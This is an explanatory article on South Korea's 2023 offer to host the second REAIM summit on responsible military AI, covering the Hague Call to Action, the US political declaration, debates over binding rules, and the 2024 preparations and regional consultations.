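# Park Jin's announcement that South Korea would host the second REAIM summit

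## The Hague summit and Park Jin's announcement

On 16 February 2023 Park Jin, then South Korea's foreign minister, announced that his country would host the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). He was speaking in The Hague at the close of the first summit, which the Netherlands had organised with South Korea as co-host. The summits bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), and they end in political documents, not treaties.

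Park's offer mattered mainly because nothing else guaranteed a second summit. The REAIM Call to Action, which governments endorsed in The Hague, contains a promise to keep talking but no date, place or host for the next meeting. In July 2022, Dutch ministers had written in the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the conference should be a stepping stone and not a one-off event. Park offered South Korea as the next host, and it held the second summit in September 2024.

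REAIM covers the whole range of military uses of AI. Much of the diplomatic argument has been about autonomous weapons, but armed forces also use AI to analyse data, support commanders' decisions and process what their sensors and spies collect. Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence, told parliament this three weeks before the summit, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023). Ollongren also mentioned logistics in a Government of the Netherlands news item on the summit's outcome. Autonomous weapons already had their own forum, a group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the ministers said REAIM would take no decisions in its place.

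Park served under President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose administration had been in office for nine months.

### How South Korea came to be co-host

The summit began with the Dutch parliament. DutchNews.nl, in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), traced it to a 2021 motion on autonomous weapons, and Courthouse News to a 2021 letter from parliament. But the motion dates from April 2019, and its text mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (2019), its eight sponsors, including Koopmans and Van Helvert, warned that new technologies would produce cheap, easily made weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale and were not covered by existing non-proliferation treaties. They wanted the government to push, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on these potential new weapons of mass destruction.

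The year 2021 probably comes from the government's answer. That October the foreign minister, Knapen, explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) how he meant to carry out the motion. He planned an international conference on AI for the end of 2022, and hoped it would be a concrete step towards agreement on norms for military AI within existing international law. (An international norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law.) This was a softer goal than the motion's, which was binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction. Dutch ministers went on describing REAIM as the way they had carried out the 2019 motion.

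In his letter, Knapen also explained why the summit was open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, a format diplomats call multistakeholder. Most AI development is civilian, so he thought it important to reach agreements with other parties as well as with states. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Conference on Responsible Military Development, Deployment and Use of AI* (2022) makes the same argument.

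By July 2022 the ministers had moved the conference to early 2023 and opened talks with 17 countries about its possible political results. Hoekstra announced the conference at the UN General Assembly that September. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the dates and the venue but mentions no partner country.

On 17 November 2022 Yoon received the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in Seoul, and the two raised their countries' relations to a "strategic partnership". Their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), has nineteen points on subjects ranging from semiconductors to North Korean missile launches. In the fifth, the leaders agreed to work together on measures for the responsible development and use of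 AI, and to co-host the REAIM summit in the Netherlands the following February. They agreed only to that summit, so Park went further three months later when he pledged that South Korea would host a second.

Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament in their January letter that the Netherlands had first approached South Korea and found it willing. The two Dutch ministries remained the organisers, and the Dutch government later credited South Korea with diplomatic work to encourage other countries to take part. Joanne Doornewaard, the Dutch ambassador in Seoul, spoke more warmly of her own government's project. *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (2023), a Korea Times article by Kang, reports that she told guests at her embassy the summit was a good example of how smaller and medium-sized countries can start an international discussion.

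### Two days in The Hague

About 2,000 people took part on 15 and 16 February. Park and Hoekstra both said on stage that participants had come from more than 80 countries. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), which the Dutch ministers sent to parliament in June, gives a fuller count of 80 national delegations and participants from more than 100 countries. The figures are compatible, since researchers and arms manufacturers could attend from countries that sent no delegation.

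In the open part of the programme, outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 break-out sessions, on subjects including drone swarms, gender bias, cyber-defence and AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Between the plenary discussions, the organisers showed a fictional film about a military data-analysis and surveillance system, in which an officer learns of "a fair chance of data bias". Companies demonstrated robot dogs, and Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition against killer robots. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met behind closed doors, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis from the following month.

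The organisers had not invited Russia, following its invasion of Ukraine the year before. Sterling (2023) adds, in the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, that Ukraine did not attend either. China attended, and its representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the United Nations.

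### The Call to Action and who endorsed it

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has 25 points on four pages. Its opening lines invite support from industry, research institutions and international organisations as well as governments. The first sixteen points are mostly acknowledgements. The endorsers accept, for instance, that they cannot foresee everything AI will do in the military domain, and that an armed force may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly but may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before enough testing. The remaining nine points, under the heading "Our call to action", mainly invite states to write national strategies and train their people, universities to do more research, and companies to share good practice.

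The endorsers say in point 6 that they "will work to ensure" that people stay answerable for the decisions they make with the help of AI, so a government that tried and failed would not have broken its promise. In point 12, on safeguards and human oversight, they add that one should bear in mind "human limitations", since people have limited time and capacity. That phrase could mean that oversight should be designed around what people can manage, or it could leave room for less oversight when decisions have to be fast. Courthouse News treated it as a caveat.

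Points 16 and 17 are the most relevant to Park's announcement. In point 16, the endorsers see a need to continue a balanced discussion among states and other parties about the benefits and risks of military AI. In point 17, they commit to continuing the global dialogue in a "multi-stakeholder and inclusive manner", without specifying who will arrange it.

Endorsing the document created no legal duty. The Government of the Netherlands' official list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, says the countries on it underline the need to put responsible AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. Just Security found the text vague about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments, but thought the number and variety of countries endorsing it gave it political weight.

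Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call. Hoekstra told the closing session that more than 60 already had, and Sterling gave the same figure. Courthouse News, DutchNews.nl and Kang reported 60, while Just Security reported 57. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 entries, and 57 is the figure to use, though one entry is Palestine, which not every government recognises as a state. The higher figures come from Hoekstra's speech and from news reports written around the closing day. Their timing suggests a rounded or provisional count that reporters passed on. The ministers later gave lower figures that are consistent with a list of 57. They wrote of "almost 60" countries in April, in the written exchange between Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren in *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66)* (2023), and of "more than 50" in their June letter.

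South Korea is on the list of endorsing countries, as are four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, the United States, Britain and France). Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse. These governments were obvious ones to win over at a second summit, and the Dutch ministers told parliament in June that they would keep involving countries that had not yet been able to join.

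### What Park announced

Park made the offer near the end of a short speech, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023), whose text comes from the South Korean foreign ministry. He thanked the Dutch, mentioned the film *Terminator*, and explained why military AI concerned South Korea in particular. He then promised that South Korea would take up AI "later this year" at the World Emerging Security Forum, an annual conference it hosts. He added that, "more importantly", the country was "proud to announce" that it would host the second REAIM summit "in Korea in cooperation with the Netherlands".

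That sentence is the whole announcement. Park then asked other countries to support the Call to Action and thanked the United States for its work on a separate political declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023) shows him delivering the line as written, in the last clip before the closing logo.

Park said South Korea would host the second summit but gave few other details. He did not define the Netherlands' role, and "in cooperation with" could have meant that it would be a full co-host or an adviser with experience. He did not name a city or any other partners, although the summit eventually had several. He also did not say what the summit should produce, whether a stronger version of the Call to Action, a set of practical rules or simply more discussion.

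Park also gave no date for the summit, although he had just given a rough one for the security forum. Kang's article gives the date as "next year" in both the headline and the text, but the sentence it quotes from Park contains no year. Kang may have got the timing from officials. It turned out to be correct, though four months after Park's announcement the Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they were still discussing the exact date with South Korea.

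Hoekstra took up the offer in his closing speech, *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023). He thanked "the two countries that have already responded to our call to action" and promised both his full support. They were the United States, for its initiative on norms and principles, and South Korea, "that will organize the next REAIM summit".

Park's offer was in a prepared text, and South Korea had co-hosted the summit that produced the Call to Action, so he was hardly reacting to a document he had just read. "Responded" therefore gives the Call too much credit. The link to the US declaration is looser still, since Just Security noted that neither document refers to the other. But the word fits the substance of South Korea's offer well enough, because the Call's endorsers had promised in point 17 to continue the dialogue and Park offered to host it. Hoekstra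 and Ollongren valued the offer on those grounds when they reported to parliament in June, saying that it would keep military AI on the political agenda and that they expected it to encourage regional involvement.

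## Why Park said South Korea should host

In his speech, Park mixed reasons for governments to talk about military AI with reasons for South Korea to host the talks. Reasons of the first kind do not by themselves show that the talks should be held in South Korea.

Park first argued that because AI is "evolving rapidly", governments must prepare and act "before it is too late". Hoekstra argued similarly at the closing event, where he compared how fast ChatGPT had developed with how slowly governments reach agreements. This is a reason to hold talks soon, but not a reason for South Korea in particular to host them.

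Park added that early action mattered "especially for Korea" because North Korea was expanding its nuclear and missile programmes. He did not explain how this threat related to AI. Choi describes two possible links in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. AI could help South Korea watch the North and recognise targets, and so deter an attack. It could also misread what the North is doing, and faster decisions could leave the two sides less time to calm a crisis. These risks are an argument for international talks, while the possible help with deterrence is mainly an argument for buying more AI. Park did not say how a summit would influence North Korea.

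He also called South Korea "a leading Asian nation in AI development", implying that it was fit to host. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) supports this, crediting the country with advanced models, companies and university laboratories. South Korea's location in Asia may have mattered as much as its standing in AI. Just Security concluded from the nationalities of the session organisers and prominent figures in The Hague that Western states and their partners were largely driving the issue, and a summit in Asia could change that.

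Park then tied the subject to his government's plan for a "digital order" that promotes freedom, solidarity and human rights. The phrase goes back to a September 2022 speech in New York, *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, in which Yoon called for "a fair and reasonable framework of voluntary norms" for digital technology. Yoon wanted equal access to data and warned against a widening digital divide between nations. He did not mention armed forces. The idea led to a domestic Digital Bill of Rights, which covers citizens' rights and the responsibilities of those who must uphold them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*. Park was therefore extending a civilian programme to the military. This connection helps explain why his government wanted to host the summit, but it gave other governments little reason to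 attend.

### The two earlier conferences

Park's best evidence that South Korea could host the summit was that it had hosted similar meetings before. He cited the Nuclear Security Summit and the Conference on Cyberspace, which Kang dates to 2012 and 2013. Another country had started each series, and the Netherlands was due to host the next meeting after South Korea's. Park said that South Korea had organised one or both meetings "together with the Netherlands and the United States". He probably meant the nuclear summit, a series that began in Washington in 2010 and moved to Seoul and then to the Netherlands.

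According to Arms Control Today's *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges* (2012), the 53 countries at the nuclear summit encouraged one another to announce, by the end of 2013, specific steps to use less highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Lee Myung-bak, then South Korea's president, acknowledged that this created no legal obligation. But 49 of the countries also made specific pledges of their own, and governments had by then completed more than 80 percent of their pledges from the Washington summit. That percentage is less reliable than it looks, because the summit series had no system for monitoring national progress. Still, it suggests that voluntary promises can lead to action when they are specific.

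The cyberspace conference is the closer parallel, since it too dealt with software and norms. With South Korea as host, delegates from 87 countries agreed on the Seoul Framework. Arms Control Today's *Conference Produces Cyber Framework* (2013) describes it as the first document in that series of conferences to set out specific elements of an open and secure cyberspace. South Korea's foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, called the results "the best common political denominator". The British foreign minister, William Hague, told the conference that countries were divided over who should govern the internet, and the framework did not settle that question.

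South Korea explained its role as co-host of the first REAIM summit in the Government of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, and mentioned only the cyberspace conference as a source of lessons. Both precedents are good evidence that South Korea can run a large meeting and get governments to agree on a text, but weaker evidence that a summit can control military AI. Park gave two reasons why that would be hard.

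### Invisible software

The first difficulty, Park said, is that AI is "primarily about invisible software, not visible hardware".

Suppose two hostile neighbours agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each. Inspectors can visit the bases and count the missiles. A government that wants a 101st has to build, move and store it, and someone may see it at each stage. Now suppose the same neighbours agree that their targeting programs will always wait for a person to confirm a target. An inspector watches a demonstration and sees the program wait. The next day, an engineer sends every unit an update that removes that step. The equipment looks the same, and there is nothing extra to count.

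Such programs can run on ordinary equipment. Courthouse News reported during the first summit that Ukrainian troops were using a mobile app that drew on satellite imagery and other information to help them fire at Russian targets. The nuclear summit had an easier subject, and Lee Myung-bak could announce in 2012 that countries had removed about 480 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over two years, including 243 kilograms from Ukraine.

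Park's word "primarily" matters because some of what AI needs is visible. Large models need many chips, and Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at over 90 percent. Governments could in principle count chips, but they would learn little from that about a small targeting program already on a soldier's phone.

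A summit can move the discussion from the software itself, which it does not make visible, to how armed forces handle it, such as how they test a program, who approves it and how they train the people who use it. Governments can describe these practices to each other and compare them, though they still have to take most of the descriptions on trust.

### Latecomers

Park's second difficulty was the political tension he expected between countries that have AI and countries that do not. He thought latecomers would resist controls that stopped them from developing their own AI, because AI is so closely tied to the economy.

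In an interview with Salama in *Exploring AI, Diplomacy, and Multilateralism in Korea*, Michal Natorski, a researcher who studied South Korean AI while based at the Dutch embassy in Seoul, points out that the same image-recognition tool can find enemies on a battlefield and defects in a product. If a treaty restricted the spread of the most accurate systems because armies could use them to select targets, countries that already had them would keep using them in their factories, while a country just starting to build an electronics industry would have to inspect its products with less accurate ones. That country's government would have good economic reasons to refuse the treaty, even if it had no military plans for AI.

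The nuclear summits had met the same objection. World Nuclear News' *World leaders renew nuclear pledges* (2012) reports that leaders in Seoul agreed that stronger security must not hamper the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In that case there was a partial technical solution. Belgium, France and the Netherlands were using highly enriched uranium to make a medical isotope, and they pledged to switch to low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for weapons. Nobody has a similar solution for image recognition, such as a model that can find cracks in a circuit board but cannot be adapted to find tanks.

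A summit helps more with this problem than with the first, because latecomers can attend, object and help shape the text before anyone asks them to accept limits. However, the Call to Action mostly avoided the conflict, since none of its points denies any country a technology. The tension Park described would return as soon as governments discussed real restrictions.

### Companies, researchers and the making of a norm

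Park promised to give priority to dialogue among governments, the private sector, civil society and academia. One reason for such dialogue is the Dutch argument that most AI development is civilian. Another is that politicians need technical help. Hoekstra admitted that, of all the people at the conference, "we politicians know the least about AI". For example, a minister who wants to promise proper testing needs an engineer to explain what testing can detect.

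Companies' choices also affect how armed forces use AI. Just Security described two corporate approaches seen in The Hague. The project behind the Future Combat Air System, a European military aircraft programme, had set up an expert commission on responsible use and involved civil society. Other companies seemed to build and sell their products without much transparency or concern for ethics.

RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, criticised the Call to Action because companies, researchers and civil society had not helped draft it. By that account, these groups took part in the summit's discussions but had much less say in its result. RSIS also said the document ignored how much military AI capabilities differ from one another.

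The hope is that these talks will produce norms. Roughly, one government writes down a practice for its own forces, others adopt similar wording, and eventually a government that ignores the practice has to explain why, although no court can punish it. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted a principle that it would take "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI. The NATO allies agreed on a very similar principle in 2021. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the United States then put almost the same sentence into the political declaration it launched in The Hague.

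So wording can spread from one ministry to dozens of governments in a few years, but it spread first among allies, who already plan and train together. It is much harder to show that their armies changed their practices. REAIM was an attempt to extend this kind of process to countries with less in common, including China.

Park led into his appeal for the Call to Action by saying that responsible military AI is "not just a technical matter, but a political one". Engineers can measure how often a program mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, but how many such mistakes are acceptable, and which countries should give something up first, are political decisions.

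### The American declaration

The American text that Park welcomed, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is no more binding than the Call but much more specific. Its first version had twelve guidelines, and the version that the United States launched in November 2023, with other governments' endorsement, has ten measures.

Governments that endorse the declaration say they will carry out these measures and publish appropriate information about how they do so. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons. Each system should have a well-defined use, and armed forces should test it throughout its life. They should also be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. Steene and Jenks say the declaration covers payroll and promotion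 software as well as weapons. Steene helped develop the declaration, and the two wrote their commentary partly to promote it.

One measure deals directly with the invisible software Park described. Under it, states should develop military AI with methods, data and documentation that their "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. The commentary makes clear that these are each country's own personnel and that outsiders need not have access. A careful army could learn a lot from such an audit, but it would decide how much to tell its neighbours.

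The two texts also attracted different countries. China endorsed the vague Call to Action but not the more demanding American declaration. Wang cites analysts' view that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options, and reports that 45 countries had joined the declaration by 13 November 2023. Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* lists South Korea among those that joined and notes that Russia and North Korea did not. By October 2024, close to 60 countries had backed the declaration, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

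South Korea supported both texts, and Park had treated them as parts of one effort in his speech. But as host of the second summit, it had to choose how closely that summit's text should follow the American one. A closer text would give armed forces more to do but would risk losing China's support.

### Would binding law be better?

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call to Action "lacks any kind of enforcement mechanisms" and adds language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". The first complaint is correct, but the second is more serious because it implies that a voluntary text can do harm. A government that has endorsed one can say it is already dealing with the problem, and diplomats can spend years refining the meaning of "responsible" without negotiating a prohibition.

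Other critics wanted more. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called at the summit for binding international norms and regulations, according to Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023). Experts quoted in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* said the Call failed to address drones that kill without human intervention, or the risk that an AI could escalate a conflict. Within two weeks of the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

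Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, doubted that a treaty was the best tool because AI changes quickly, treaties are hard to update, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. Courthouse News illustrated the last point with a Japanese system for sorting pastries, which developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells. Her objection is a good one against a treaty that lists forbidden programs, but it is weaker against a treaty about conduct, since a duty to keep a person in charge of lethal decisions need not become outdated with each new model. Sanders also said that more export controls would be useful, but Park expected latecomers to resist that sort of limit.

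Hoekstra, by contrast, said that work on AI was "much more about risk management" than traditional arms control. This fits the technology well, because governments cannot count and destroy AI as they can missiles, and they want many of its uses to continue. But risk management can be compulsory. For example, the 2012 nuclear summit, one of Park's own precedents, set 2014 as the target for bringing into force a treaty amendment that obliges states to protect their nuclear material. At the time, 55 of the 97 necessary countries had ratified it, but the United States, which had started the summit series, had not yet done so.

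That example also weakens Dorsey's second complaint, because it shows a voluntary summit supporting binding law. The parallel is imperfect because governments only had to ratify an existing nuclear amendment, while military AI had no treaty to ratify.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue for two more years but no commitment to binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so any single country can block a result, and activists blamed Russia and the United States. This suggests that the main obstacle to binding rules is the opposition of powerful states, which would exist even without any Call to Action. Voluntary texts may still be part of the problem, because the United States has promoted one of its own while, according to the activists,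 resisting stronger language in Geneva.

Dorsey stayed involved in the process. Utrecht University's *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM* records that she later advised the Global Commission, an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the first summit.

### Interests Park did not mention

Park presented the offer as a service to other countries, but South Korea also stood to gain from it, most obviously in diplomatic standing. The Yoon government's slogan for a larger role in world affairs was "Global Pivotal State". Park did not use it in The Hague, but in a later press release, carried by PublicNow (2024), his ministry described its work on REAIM as part of South Korea's efforts "to contribute as a Global Pivotal State" to international norms.

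Analysts explain the appeal of such a role in different ways. Draudt-Véjares and Lee see South Korea as a middle power that aligns itself with the United States to gain leverage and keep a diplomatic voice. They are writing about chips and industry under a later government, so their account is background to Park's offer and not proof of his motives. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is closer to the summit's subject. It presents South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" that can mediate between great powers, and treats the opacity of AI as an opportunity for them. When nobody can fully explain how a system reaches its results, governments have to rely on certification, audits and disclosure, which a capable middle power can help design. On this reading, the opacity of AI makes a summit host more useful.

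Carnegie Council (2024) called REAIM one of the few venues where Chinese and American officials discuss the governance of military AI. South Korea also had practical reasons to want the two countries to talk, since it depends on the United States for its security and has close economic ties with China.

South Korea was also planning to use military AI. It said on the Dutch summit website that it had a "Defense AI Strategy", but Park did not mention this in his speech. According to Natorski, the country is developing unmanned systems, early-warning systems and AI for command and control. Choi attributes the push to a shrinking supply of recruits, the planned transfer of wartime command from the United States to South Korea, and the threat from the North. A government with these plans has an interest in helping to decide what counts as responsible use, and voluntary norms would leave it free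 to carry them out. This reason is inferred from South Korea's position; Park did not give it. It would also explain why he spoke of preventing "wrong uses" of military AI but did not propose prohibiting any.

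## Preparations under Park Jin and Cho Tae-yul

When Park left The Hague, South Korea had promised a summit but had not named a date, a city or a full list of partners. It settled these over the next year and a half, first under Park for eleven months and then under his successor, Cho Tae-yul.

### Park's remaining months in office

The first public step came on 11 July 2023, when the two countries' leaders, Yoon and Rutte, had lunch in Vilnius during a NATO summit. They agreed to work closely together for "concrete results" at the second REAIM summit, which they expected to take place in Korea the following year. *Yoon, Dutch PM agree to deepen cooperation in semiconductors* (The Korea Times, 2023) attributes this account to Yoon's office. As the headline suggests, military AI was a minor item at the lunch, and Yoon's office did not explain what would count as a concrete result.

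Most of the other public activity under Park fell within ten days in December. On 4 and 5 December, South Korea and the UN's disarmament office held their annual joint conference in Geneva, this time on the governance of military AI. The audience included delegates to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum where governments negotiate arms treaties, so South Korea could reach many of the diplomats it would later need. Participants discussed AI in military decision-making and in weapons, the legal problems, and what armed forces could learn from civilian approaches to AI. Rhee Dong-yeol, the foreign ministry's ambassador for international security affairs, said he hoped the conference would help prepare for the second summit. In its announcement of the conference, the ministry wrote that the summit would be in Seoul the next year. This is the earliest known official document that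 names the city.

Park opened the World Emerging Security Forum in Seoul on 5 December. He had promised in The Hague that the forum would discuss AI that year. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first session dealt with the responsible use of AI, including its military uses, and participants wanted companies to take an active part in discussions about regulation. The promise was easy to keep, because South Korea had already been holding sessions on AI and international security at the forum before the first REAIM summit, as it noted on the Government of the Netherlands website. The ministry's summary of Park's remarks covers disinformation and North Korea's exploitation of cryptocurrency, but not armed forces or the coming summit.

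A week later Yoon made a state visit to the Netherlands. In the ninth point of their twenty-point joint statement of 13 December, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), he and Rutte committed both countries to "co-hosting the REAIM Summit 2024". This settled the Dutch role, which Park had left open, and made a foreign minister's offer a commitment between two leaders. The statement gave no city, dates or plan for what the summit should produce, but Yoon and Rutte also agreed to hold working-level consultations on subjects including emerging technologies and arms control, where officials could settle such details.

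### The change of minister

Six days after the joint statement, Yoon announced that Cho would replace Park, who was leaving to run in the April 2024 parliamentary elections, according to *Impact Player*, a profile of Cho by the American think tank CSIS. Yoon formally appointed Cho on 10 January 2024, as The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Cho Tae-yeol as New Foreign Minister* reports, and Park left office the same day. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own list, *Former Ministers*, dates Cho's term from 12 January.

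Neither man seems to have treated REAIM as a major part of his job. At his farewell ceremony, Park spoke about better relations with Japan and stronger American protection against North Korea's nuclear weapons. The summit is not among the achievements listed in The Korea Times' *Outgoing FM says S. Korea-Japan ties 'completely normalized' thanks to Yoon* (2024). Cho, a career diplomat who had specialised in trade and served as ambassador to the UN, did not mention REAIM or AI in *Inauguration Speech by H.E. Cho Tae-yul Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2024). He thanked Park for completing the framework of the "Global Pivotal State" vision and promised "tangible achievements" in realising it. The summit, which the president had already agreed to host, fitted that aim well.

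No public record shows what Park personally did to prepare the summit after The Hague, or what he handed over to Cho, but the work continued without a visible break. On 26 February, about six weeks after Cho's term began, officials from 15 countries met in Singapore for the first regional consultation. Youn Jong Kwon, the South Korean foreign ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs, gave opening remarks. Such a meeting would be hard to arrange in six weeks, so the planning probably began under Park.

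Yoon remained president throughout, and his agreement with the Dutch did not depend on who was foreign minister. Responsibility below the minister is harder to trace, because the ministry put forward Rhee in its announcements in December, Youn in February and another ambassador, Lee Won Ik, by June. This suggests that the ministry ran the project as an institution, with no single official in charge from beginning to end. On the Dutch side, Ruben Brekelmans had replaced Ollongren as defence minister by the time of the summit.

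The earliest known document to give both the summit's city and its exact dates, 9 and 10 September, is *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement of the Singapore meeting. The ministry published it on 29 February, under Cho, but mentioned the dates only in passing, as if they were already settled, and could have chosen them before Park left.

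### Five regional consultations

The Singapore meeting was the first of five that South Korea and the Netherlands organised with regional partners before the Seoul summit. They wanted to hear how governments in each region saw military AI and to involve them early. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five and wrote the fullest account, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). South Korea and the Netherlands help fund UNIDIR, so her account is not fully independent, but she does report where governments disagreed.

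| Region | Place and dates (2024) | Regional co-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore, 26–27 February | Singapore |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul, 22–23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi, 5–6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 13–14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

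Each in-person meeting lasted two days. On the first day, the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue led a forecasting exercise in which participants worked through practical problems, including the consequences of buying surveillance AI from abroad and how commanders would make decisions when tension was high and time was short. On the second day, governments presented their views. The organisers asked them about their region's main challenges, how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to military AI, what good practices they could share, and what should happen next. The online meeting had no forecasting exercise.

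A second Just Security analysis, published shortly before the Seoul summit, said that India, Brazil and South Africa had held back from the Call to Action because they were cautious about building norms outside the UN, and that the organisers hoped to win them over this time. All three took part in the consultations, India in Singapore, South Africa in Nairobi and Brazil in Santiago, so the organisers could hear their objections months before asking them to endorse anything.

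Guests at the Singapore workshop included China, Australia, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) gives a total of 15 countries, including the three hosts.

Mwende (2024) reports in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* that a dozen African countries, from Morocco to Namibia, joined the Kenyan hosts in Nairobi. Charles Kahariri, the head of Kenya's armed forces, told them that a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for military AI was essential, more than the Call to Action had offered. Fourteen Latin American and Caribbean countries attended in Santiago, where the organisers extended the subject to policing, border security and organised crime because these matter so much to the region's security.

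Afina found broad agreement that military AI must comply with international law, that people must remain responsible for its use, and that countries need more training. The differences were often about emphasis. Latin American governments paid more attention to human rights law, which also applies outside wars, while governments in the group that met in Istanbul worried about non-state armed groups. Asian governments stressed realistic ways to monitor and enforce compliance. Park had raised the difficulty of doing this when he called AI invisible software, and the consultations did not solve it.

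Some governments disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that keeping a person involved in each decision was not always feasible or even desirable, for instance when software defends a network against a cyberattack. A commander would still be responsible for the operation but would not control each step.

Governments also disagreed about who should write the rules. Some held that only states should negotiate and adopt norms, and that companies and civil society should help carry them out. Others wanted companies and civil society to take part in the formal discussions. Governments were divided on this within regions as well as between them. The disagreement helps explain why a multistakeholder summit can still produce a text written by governments, which was RSIS's complaint about the Call to Action. Some of the governments the organisers wanted to attract preferred a text written that way.

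Many countries with fewer resources were thinking of buying AI systems from abroad, and Afina thought they would benefit from guidance on checking that such purchases comply with the law. This gives the latecomers Park described a further reason to take part in the talks. Governments across the regions told the organisers they wanted to move from principles to implementation.

The South Korean foreign ministry said it would incorporate the opinions it had gathered into its preparations. It is difficult to measure how much it did so, because participants in the consultations did not negotiate a text. A group of 35 countries, including China, did that separately before the summit, according to Just Security. The organisers held another five regional consultations before the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*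 (2026).

### The preparatory team

By June 2024 the foreign ministry had a dedicated team for the summit under Lee Won Ik. On 3 June Lee chaired a meeting in Seoul to review the preparations. It brought together the foreign and defence ministries, the army, navy and air force, two defence research bodies and the personal data protection commission, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Lee told them that the REAIM summit and the AI Seoul Summit, a separate meeting that South Korea had hosted in May, showed the country's "pivotal role" in establishing international norms for AI, although he was promoting his own project and the REAIM summit was still three months away. Later that week he spoke at the consultation in Nairobi.

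South Korea's defence and foreign ministries organised the summit together, as their Dutch counterparts had in The Hague. The Asia Business Daily later wrote that the two South Korean ministries had worked together at every stage of the preparations and called the summit a successful example of military diplomacy. Their partnership was useful because the armed forces have to carry out any text on testing and training that a foreign ministry negotiates.

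The defence ministry was hosting two other international meetings in Seoul the week of the REAIM summit. Defence ministers from the countries that contribute to the UN Command in South Korea were meeting on 10 September, and the Seoul Defense Dialogue was on 11 and 12 September. At the June meeting, the ministries agreed to coordinate all three events, so a defence minister could attend more than one on the same trip.

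This may partly explain why Just Security expected more defence ministers than foreign ministers at the REAIM summit, which it took as a sign that defence ministries were becoming alert to the need for these discussions. That may also be true, but convenient timing would have had a similar effect. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also used the occasion to discuss further military cooperation with his Dutch and Singaporean counterparts, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2024).

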